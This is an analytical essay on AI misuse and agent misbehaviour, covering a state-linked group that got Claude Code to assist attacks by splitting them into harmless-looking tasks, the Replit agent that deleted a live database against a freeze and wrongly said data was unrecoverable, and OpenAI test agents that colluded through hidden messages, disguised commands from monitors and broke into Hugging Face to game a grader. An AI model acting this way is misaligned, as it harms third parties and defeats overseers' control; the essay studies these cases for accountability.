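Participants in trials do tasks that researchers set, whereas AI companies' reports on banned accounts show what malicious users attempt on their own. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* says that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. But most of the cases that companies describe in detail involve hacking, fraud or propaganda.

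Organised groups were behind the largest of these cases in 2025. That October, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new abilities. The next month, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and built the system that directed it, which a novice would have struggled to do.

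Two cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report involve people closer to the feared novice. In one, a criminal in Britain sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written its central parts without Claude. In the other, North Koreans who couldn't write basic code or professional English used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies.

None of these people was a beginner at everything. The ransomware seller knew how to find customers, and the North Koreans had a government behind them. A model helps most when its user lacks only one skill. Both of the 2026 biology studies recruited people who lacked nearly all the relevant skills, so someone who is competent in a laboratory but can't design an experiment might gain more than the participants did. METR points out that trials with experts are much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit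 and it isn't clear how to score original research.

The reports don't show what proportion of malicious users are skilled, because companies publish the cases they detect and find interesting. This leaves out novices who give up after a refusal, as well as experts who escape detection or use a model on a private computer. The reports do show that skilled groups find models worth using, so it would be a mistake to design safeguards only against amateurs.

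### Is safety a property of the model?

The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got Claude to help with an attack by splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The group also claimed to work for a security firm that was testing a client's defences, and real security firms make the same requests every day.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, described this problem in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an answer is safe depends on who is asking and why, which the model usually can't know. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful document. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open the document, which the model never sees. A model that refused all such emails would also have to refuse ordinary office correspondence.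 They think trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse.

They conclude that the main defences should be elsewhere. For example, email providers can scan links, and companies can fix flaws in their software. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this *downstream* safety, meaning safety in the setting where people use a system. Engineers judge a self-driving car this way, considering the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. *Upstream* safety concerns the model itself, including whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

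The argument is right about requests that have common innocent uses. It also explains why a refusal system that followed its rules perfectly would still have let the spies through. But it doesn't remove the maker's responsibility. Even if safety isn't a property of the model, the maker of a closed model runs some of the downstream defences and can build safety into the service. Anthropic discovered the group by looking at patterns of activity across accounts, which weren't visible in any single request.

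Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections do belong in the model and that blanket statements against either approach are unhelpful. As in the dispute over regulating models or uses, it helps to distinguish requests by how many innocent explanations they have. A request for persuasive writing has a great many, while a request for help in making a pathogen more dangerous has very few. When there are few, a model can refuse without knowing who is asking, and the few scientists who need an answer can apply for special access.

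The maker also decides how much the model knows and how readily it helps. Safeguards rarely seem to have hindered participants in the computer-based study, where 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of trouble with them. However, some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and many of the questions came from published tests that a biology student might reasonably ask about.

Makers can adjust a model's safeguards to the risk they measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial of two Anthropic models that found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections. Even without knowing each user's intentions, the company could know that Opus 4 would help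 a malicious user more than Sonnet 4 would.

### What Moonshot removed from training

Refusals leave the dangerous ability in the model, where a clever prompt or further training may bring it out. A maker can instead try to keep the model from learning it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tested this approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with a much larger second round of training. The company noticed that the model got better at hacking as this training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

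Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without this material. In each task, a version had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software into a working attack. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek 85.7%.

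The comparison shows that the maker's choice of training data changes what users can do. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and users' conduct did not contribute to the increase.

But the removal had a much smaller effect than training the model to program better. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points from Kimi K3's, and the removal reduced that rise by fewer than ten points, or about a sixth. Writing an attack takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing code, so a company can't remove a model's ability to write attacks without losing some of its ability to repair code. An attacker can also try more than one flaw. If the released model has an 81% chance of exploiting each of two unrelated flaws, it has a 96% chance of exploiting at least one, compared with 99% for the version trained on everything.

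Moonshot's test doesn't show the most that filtering can achieve, because the company started from an existing model instead of training one from scratch on filtered data. Filtering may also work better for specialised facts than for general skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained small models from scratch without text about biological threats. The models stayed good at other subjects and resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering protects less against a user who already has the right documents.

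Filtering also has a drawback for defenders, because a model that is worse at attacking software is probably worse at showing the software's owners where it is vulnerable.

### When the maker can't take the model back

Moonshot published the weights in early November, so it can no longer monitor or withdraw people's copies, or fix safeguards that turn out to be weak. Users can also train the model further to stop it refusing. The methods that caught the spies using Claude don't work on these copies.

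METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials depends on this difference between closed and open-weight models. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than its maker thought, the maker can tighten the safeguards, and the public will have faced a higher risk for a few months. The maker of an open-weight model can't do that. For the same reason, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

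British and American government testers had Kimi K3, the weaker predecessor, attempt a multi-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. A malicious novice would still need to get that initial access.

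Security is also an argument for releasing weights. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). A hospital may be unable to send its code to a foreign company or pay for the best closed model. Open models also help researchers, as Ng argued, and no company can cut off users' access or change their models without notice.

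The argument that the same expertise helps defenders has merit for hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, but the benefit depends on how quickly defenders act. A large software company may repair a flaw within days, while a small firm may run the old version for years. The argument is weaker for biology, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen doesn't provide a vaccine, and developing one takes far longer than patching a program.

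Moonshot's rule says its open models should not exceed the hacking ability that closed models already offer. The company says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is useful, but it rises as closed models improve. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The rule also compares open models with closed ones whose makers can watch for attacks and ban the attackers, so an open model can pose more risk than a closed one of equal ability.

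A similar difficulty affects uplift trials. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned a dangerous biological procedure on paper. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did, because anyone can already download Kimi K3. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work. Reflection is now running laboratory trials for more capable models.

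Comparing a new model with an existing one is a fair way to measure what one release adds. But if every company does this, the standard falls a little with each release. If each new open model gave novices 10% more help than the one before, a small trial would never detect the increase. After eight releases, novices would be getting more than twice as much help, and every company could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. To detect this, researchers need to keep comparing novices who use the models with novices who have only the internet.

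## AI agents that did harm no user asked for

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, rather than only answering questions. When an agent does harm, the person who gave it the task may not have wanted that harm, and may even have forbidden it. That person is therefore harder to blame than the users of Grok's image editor, who got the pictures they asked for.

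### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Replit sells such agents partly to people who can't program. On the ninth day, despite Lemkin's order to freeze all changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

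Many programmers said Lemkin had given the agent too much access. Professionals experiment on a copy of a database and block access to the live one. Lemkin had already complained that the agent was inventing data, so he had reason not to rely on it to follow instructions.

It is fair to say the agent had too much access, but that is mainly a criticism of the product's design, because Replit had decided what the agent could reach. By default, it worked on the live application's database. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and no part of the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company soon began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any.

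The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This statement is poor evidence of what went wrong, because language models can produce plausible but false explanations of their behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents' users were OpenAI's own researchers, so an inexperienced customer was not to blame.

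The researchers were running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. As KQED put it, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Some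 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR (2026), about 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

These agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives some evidence of their motives. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and quickly worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task. But they had read that a grader would check how they obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face because they wanted a passing grade, but explanations differ on what they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, while Hugging Face thought they were after the answers to the test, according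 to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to defeat. Many of the agents already had the right flag and could have passed by submitting it.

Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One refused to take part. Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. A third then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

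OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports the view that impossible tasks contributed to the incident. Beforehand, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that gets no credit for reporting that a task is impossible has a reason to keep looking for another way to pass, which resembles the incentive that Kalai and colleagues found behind invented citations.

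OpenAI also examined a training run that had contributed to the internal model. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. Through its reward signals, OpenAI may have unintentionally taught its models to break out of tests, much as it had once taught ChatGPT to flatter through thumbs-up ratings.

The independent investigators did not test that explanation, because how training led to the behaviour was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators could not run the internal model, and they had so many transcripts that they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warned that Sol made errors and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. The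 main facts are well supported, because OpenAI and the investigators agree on them, but the account of why training produced such agents comes only from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had several warnings. It says an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the internal service, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. After security staff blocked one route and rebuilt the service, the tests resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation either.

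OpenAI says that the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Even if that is true, it describes a failure of the company's organisation. A company generally can't avoid responsibility by showing that employees who knew of a danger failed to tell the decision-makers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI staff linked the activity to the intrusion the next day.

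OpenAI could have run the test more safely. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and METR thinks these classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less prone to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The company's automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

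A hundredfold reduction would not by itself make such a test safe. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. Seven agents might have achieved much less, since the attack depended on hundreds sharing discoveries, but some of those discoveries came from individual agents.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because researchers can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops it from trying. But a test without the usual safeguards needs stronger containment, and OpenAI restarted this one after its containment had already failed.

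### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and put growth ahead of safety.

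Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. His other claim is that its testing is a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. People more often apply the term to a polluted river or a blocked road. The attack exposed five customer datasets at one company, so Bonta has to show a wider danger. He alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

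The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter much more than the penalties.

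In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That reply makes the attack look more foreseeable, because OpenAI could plan for a danger that every major lab has identified, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

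### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" which showed that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate, but defendants in California can no longer answer a claim for damages by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence in lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

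The common law has long been stricter with keepers of wild animals than AB 316 is with defendants in AI cases. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper generally has to pay, however strong the cage was. AB 316 only removes an excuse. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

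AB 316 applies to companies that use agents as well as those that make them. Suppose a travel agency lets an agent manage its bookings, and the agent cancels a customer's flight for no reason. Neither the agency nor the developer can defend itself by saying that the software acted alone. The agency can still blame the developer for selling an unreliable agent, and the developer can blame the agency for letting the agent cancel flights without approval. The law leaves that dispute to the court.

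It is less clear whether the law affects Bonta's suit, because the law concerns harm to the plaintiff and he is suing over a danger to the public. The law would apply more directly if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. The AI Act allows it to fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

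The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the attacks happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The exemption makes much less sense once an experiment has damaged someone else's computers than it does for work that stays inside a laboratory, where it spares researchers paperwork for products that may never go on sale. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, so a law that covers only released products could fail to cover it.

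### Accident, misuse and structure

The Hugging Face attack is also a good test of the categories that AI safety researchers use. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, set out an influential version. People usually sorted risks into *misuse*, where someone uses AI to do harm, and *accidents*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this directed attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal's decision or a software fault. They added a *structural* perspective, which covers how technology changes the environment in which people make decisions, for example by intensifying competition or making safety more costly.

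Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her, but Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking during self-driving. They attributed that decision partly to pressure to make the car perform well against competitors. Calling the death an accident suggests that Uber should repair the car, but it doesn't explain why the engineers thought it was worth driving with automatic emergency braking turned off.

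More recent lists keep the same broad division with different names.

| | Someone intends harm | Nobody intends harm | Harm from wider conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | misuse | accidents | structure |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | misuse | misalignment, mistakes | structural risks |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | malicious use | malfunctions | systemic risks |

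The names in the last column mean different things. Google DeepMind uses *structural risks* for harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses *systemic risks* for the effects of widespread AI use, including on jobs and human autonomy.

*Misalignment* broadly means that a system pursues ends, or uses means, that neither its maker nor its user wanted. Google DeepMind's definition is narrower and requires the system to know that the developer doesn't want the result. If an agent causes harm without realising it, the company calls that a *mistake*. In one of its examples, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

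By this test, the attack on Hugging Face was misalignment, since the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. The Replit deletion is harder to classify. The agent had access to Lemkin's order, which suggests misalignment, but it may have failed to connect the order with the command it was running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this difficulty by counting both unreliable behaviour and loss of control as "malfunctions".

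On these lists, Steven Schwartz's invented citations would count as an accident, a mistake or a malfunction, not as misuse.

### Does "accident" excuse the company?

In January 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to dividing AI risks into "accident" and "misuse" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. The post is about "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, but the argument applies to smaller harms too. Krueger thinks "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, and so excuses companies that should have taken it seriously, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the harm. In Krueger's view, most of the danger lies between the two, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk to others for a large personal gain. Krueger compares the problem to climate change and expects companies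 to release AI recklessly unless regulation stops them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as the public blamed Boeing for the two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. He thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful.

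The California lawsuit supports Shah's view. Bonta blames OpenAI throughout, though he doesn't claim that anyone there wanted to attack Hugging Face. But he opens by criticizing the "rogue" AI story, which shows that he shares Krueger's fear that the wrong description could let OpenAI escape blame.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction on different grounds. Byrnes argued that if an AI kills everyone, it matters whether the people who switched it on wanted that. Newcomers tend to assume they did, Byrnes finds, even after hearing repeatedly that the worry is about an AI its makers can't control, so a word for harm that nobody wanted helps correct them. Byrnes also doesn't think calling harm an accident excuses it, since a driver who closes their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally hits a shop is still to blame.

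Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and asked whether "intended" meant that people sought the result or only that they could predict it. Much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity. Classifying a harm as either an accident or misuse shows only whether someone sought it, not whether they should have expected it.

In the Hugging Face case, the evidence suggests that nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, but that the company should have expected something like it. Byrnes is right that the lack of intent should be noted, because otherwise people might look for a saboteur. Krueger is also right that the inquiry shouldn't end there. The ordinary word for harm that someone didn't want but should have prevented is negligence. Krueger later narrowed the dispute by clarifying that the main objection is to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, not to either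 word.

Krueger's wider claim, that incentives are the main problem, is harder to test. Anthropic's agents also broke out of tests that summer, which could be because competition makes every lab careless or because such agents are difficult to contain. Under Google DeepMind's definition, the Hugging Face attack was not structural, because OpenAI could have prevented it alone by acting on its warnings. Incentives may still explain why OpenAI didn't act, as with Uber's brake. An inquiry could look for evidence in records of who decided to restart the tests, what deadlines they faced and what consequences they expected from a delay. Such records could also support or refute Bonta's allegation of a culture that put growth over safety.

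### Should we separate misuse from misalignment?

Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI, went further than Krueger. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) argued that researchers should stop separating misuse from misalignment, because people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to do something harmful on its own. After the first instruction, the agent may look the same as one that chose the harmful goal itself.

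Ngo begins with the technical claim that work to prevent either misuse or misalignment largely prevents the other. A company has to monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment, and can do both with much the same tools. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do something its maker has forbidden, usually comes from a person but could also come from another AI. Checking whether a model is hiding bad intentions is also similar to checking whether someone has tampered with it so that it misbehaves on a secret signal.

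The events of July 2026 support much of this. OpenAI built its hacking classifiers to stop malicious users, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many actions by agents that had no malicious user. The agent that received a six-minute deadline was under pressure from another AI, as Ngo had described. A monitor also has to expect deception whether or not there is a malicious user. In small trials, Wijk and colleagues found commands that agents had successfully disguised in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

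But some measures address only one of the problems. Banning a criminal's account or checking a customer's identity would not have affected OpenAI's agents. Changing what training rewards may stop an agent from cheating on its own initiative, but it won't necessarily stop the agent from carrying out an attack that a user orders. An agent that follows its user's wishes more faithfully could even be more useful to a criminal. Ngo's claim therefore holds for safeguards that monitor or block actions, but is weaker for those that remove the reason for the action.

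In the second step, on governance, Ngo argues that misuse and misalignment both vary so much with who is involved that the terms don't help policymakers. For example, restricting open-weight models might hinder terrorists who are building biological weapons, but it might also deprive defenders of tools against a government that is building them. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a lone server is a different problem from one running throughout an army. Ngo would replace both terms with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of people and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. Policymakers would then ask how large the coalition is, and usually wouldn't need to know whether the people or the AIs were in charge.

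This helps potential victims. While Hugging Face was under attack, it had to close the same security holes whether the attacker was a criminal gang, a government or a runaway experiment. Ngo's point about size is also sound, because a measure that stops a lone amateur may do nothing against a state.

It works less well after the attack, when someone has to decide whom to hold responsible. If a person had ordered 700 agents to break into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have brought criminal charges, because American law punishes intentional unauthorised access to computers. Since nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack, the more natural response is a civil case about the company's precautions, and Bonta brought one. The two responses also deter different people. The threat of prison may deter a would-be hacker, but not researchers who don't know they are causing an attack.

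Ngo's replacement also doesn't cover the event. OpenAI's agents formed something like a coalition, but they took control of other people's computers to pass a test, not to seize power. A policy aimed only at illegitimate grabs for power might have missed them until the attack was under way.

### What each label recommends

The label matters because it suggests what to fix. The table below applies the labels to four events, including the state-linked group's use of Claude Code for spying.

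| Event | Label | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | accident | keep the emergency brake on |
| | structural risk | require working brakes in every company's test cars |
| Replit deletion | inexpert use | teach customers to keep live data out of reach |
| | mistake or misalignment | separate the databases by default and require approval for deletions |
| Spying with Claude Code | misuse | look for suspicious patterns across accounts and ban the users |
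| | mistake | train the model to recognise an attack split into harmless-looking tasks |
| Hugging Face attack | misalignment | stop rewarding cheating, and give credit for reporting an impossible task |
| | negligent accident | isolate the tests properly and stop them when an alarm goes off |
| | structural risk | set the same testing rules for every lab |

Every event here fits more than one label, so choosing only one could mean losing a useful safeguard. If OpenAI treated the attack purely as misalignment, it might retrain its models and leave the next test just as easy to escape. If it only made its test environments more secure, it would still be training agents to look for ways out. OpenAI says it is doing both, and has promised stricter alignment requirements, more isolated test environments and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

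The recommendations also differ in who can carry them out and how quickly. Replit could separate its databases within days because it knew what had gone wrong. Finding out why training produced agents that attack other companies takes longer. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough inquiries, the investigators would also remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

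Rules for every lab take the longest to establish because governments have to agree on them, but they would address Krueger's worry about competition. A company that stops a test for a month to investigate an alarm falls a month behind any competitor that doesn't. If every company had to stop after such an alarm, each would lose less ground to its competitors by being cautious.

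## Whom people blame and how policy assigns responsibility

Jurors and voters decide who caused a harm and who deserves the blame, but they rarely sort AI incidents into misuse, mistakes and misalignment. Psychologists have begun to study how people assign cause and blame when AI is involved. The results depend a great deal on whom the description of the incident mentions.

### Who caused the bank hack?

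Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to read about a fictional crime in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The researchers varied the story over five studies, recruiting 50 people for the first and about 160 for each of the others.

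In one version, Brown orders the AI to break into the accounts. Participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown 51 and the AI 80 in that version.

People care whether the user wanted the harm, but they still blamed Brown when he had not wanted it. In a third version, he only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI decides on its own that money would increase its influence. Participants still gave him average ratings of 48 for causation and 49 for blame. Individual answers varied widely, with some people blaming him heavily and others hardly at all.

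Participants were more lenient towards an AI in the same position. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, the AI's causal rating was only 27. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did, the ratings were 56 for the AI and 84 for Brown. This pattern may help companies whose chatbots give harmful advice, since the user is the one who acts on it. But Brown knew he was committing a crime, while a patient who follows bad medical advice doesn't know it is bad.

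The fourth study added a developer who had behaved badly. In the table, the first number is the average causation rating and the number in brackets is the blame rating.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 (87) | 62 (47) | not mentioned |
| Same, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 86 (88) | 54 (49) | 78 (78) |
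| User asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 (50) | 80 (74) | not mentioned |
| Same, and the developer had tested too little | 38 (36) | 73 (68) | 82 (82) |

Mentioning the developer did not lower the ratings of the user who ordered the crime. When the user had only asked for money, it lowered the user's ratings but didn't significantly change the AI's.

Including the developer raised the total blame people assigned, rather than only dividing a fixed amount among more parties. In the version where Brown orders the crime, the total rose from 134 to 215, so the developer's blame was added to the blame on Brown and the AI. In the other version, the total rose by just over 60 points while the developer received 82, so less than a quarter of the developer's blame replaced blame on Brown and the AI. Most people seem to accept that two parties can both be very much at fault, especially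 when one of them meant to do harm.

The fall in Brown's ratings is less certain than it looks in the table. It was only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing two studies whose participants had average ages of about 38 and 46. The new version of the story also has Brown leave the AI unattended while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to watch it. That ought to have raised his blame, so the developer's presence may have lowered it by more than the fall in ratings, but the study can't separate the two effects.

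In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This added no new wrongdoer to the story, but when Brown had only asked for money, his causal rating was 25, half of what it had been when the story treated the AI as a single thing. If that result holds up, a lawyer could reduce a jury's blame of a user by describing the system in more detail.

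Short fictional stories also present as settled facts that real cases leave in dispute. In one version, Brown was "a malicious user", and in another the AI "took the initiative". The two sides disagree about such points in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, where OpenAI has pleaded misuse. A jury also hears weeks of evidence and a judge's instructions, which may change its first impressions.

### Blame for manipulative chatbots

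People find it harder to assign blame when they don't notice that anything is wrong. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people, most of them young, 11 conversations in which a chatbot manipulated its user. Each came with a neutral answer for comparison.

In one conversation, a chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor, and 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. In another, a chatbot gave a list of academic references that some participants suspected it had invented, and 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. When a chatbot flattered its user excessively, six people blamed the user, and one said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

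Shi and colleagues conclude that people who noticed the manipulation and thought it deceptive often blamed the company's design choices, while those who missed it or considered it normal more often blamed the model or the user. They don't report figures that directly link noticing to blame. The difference may instead come from what the AI did, since a fake counselling licence looks like something a company did on purpose, while a wrong reference looks like a malfunction.

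If their interpretation is right, subtle manipulation benefits the company in two ways, because it is more likely to work and less likely to make users blame the company. About half of the participants failed to notice that a chatbot was padding out its answer, even though the researchers had asked them to judge whether it was manipulative. Disclaimers also made it harder to assign blame. One participant thought the model and the company were both responsible, but that the disclaimer put the company in "a grey area".

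### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can be blamed for events over which they had only limited control. That person serves as a *moral crumple zone*, protecting the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the computer accepted the readings again and the warning came back.

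The pilots had made a basic error, and American news reports focused on it. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish points out that aviation rules reinforce this focus on the crew. In the United States the pilot in command is responsible for the flight, even though the autopilot does most of the flying.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said she had been streaming a television programme, so she clearly bore some of the blame. But Uber's safety plan relied on a person watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking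 over within seconds, which people are bad at.

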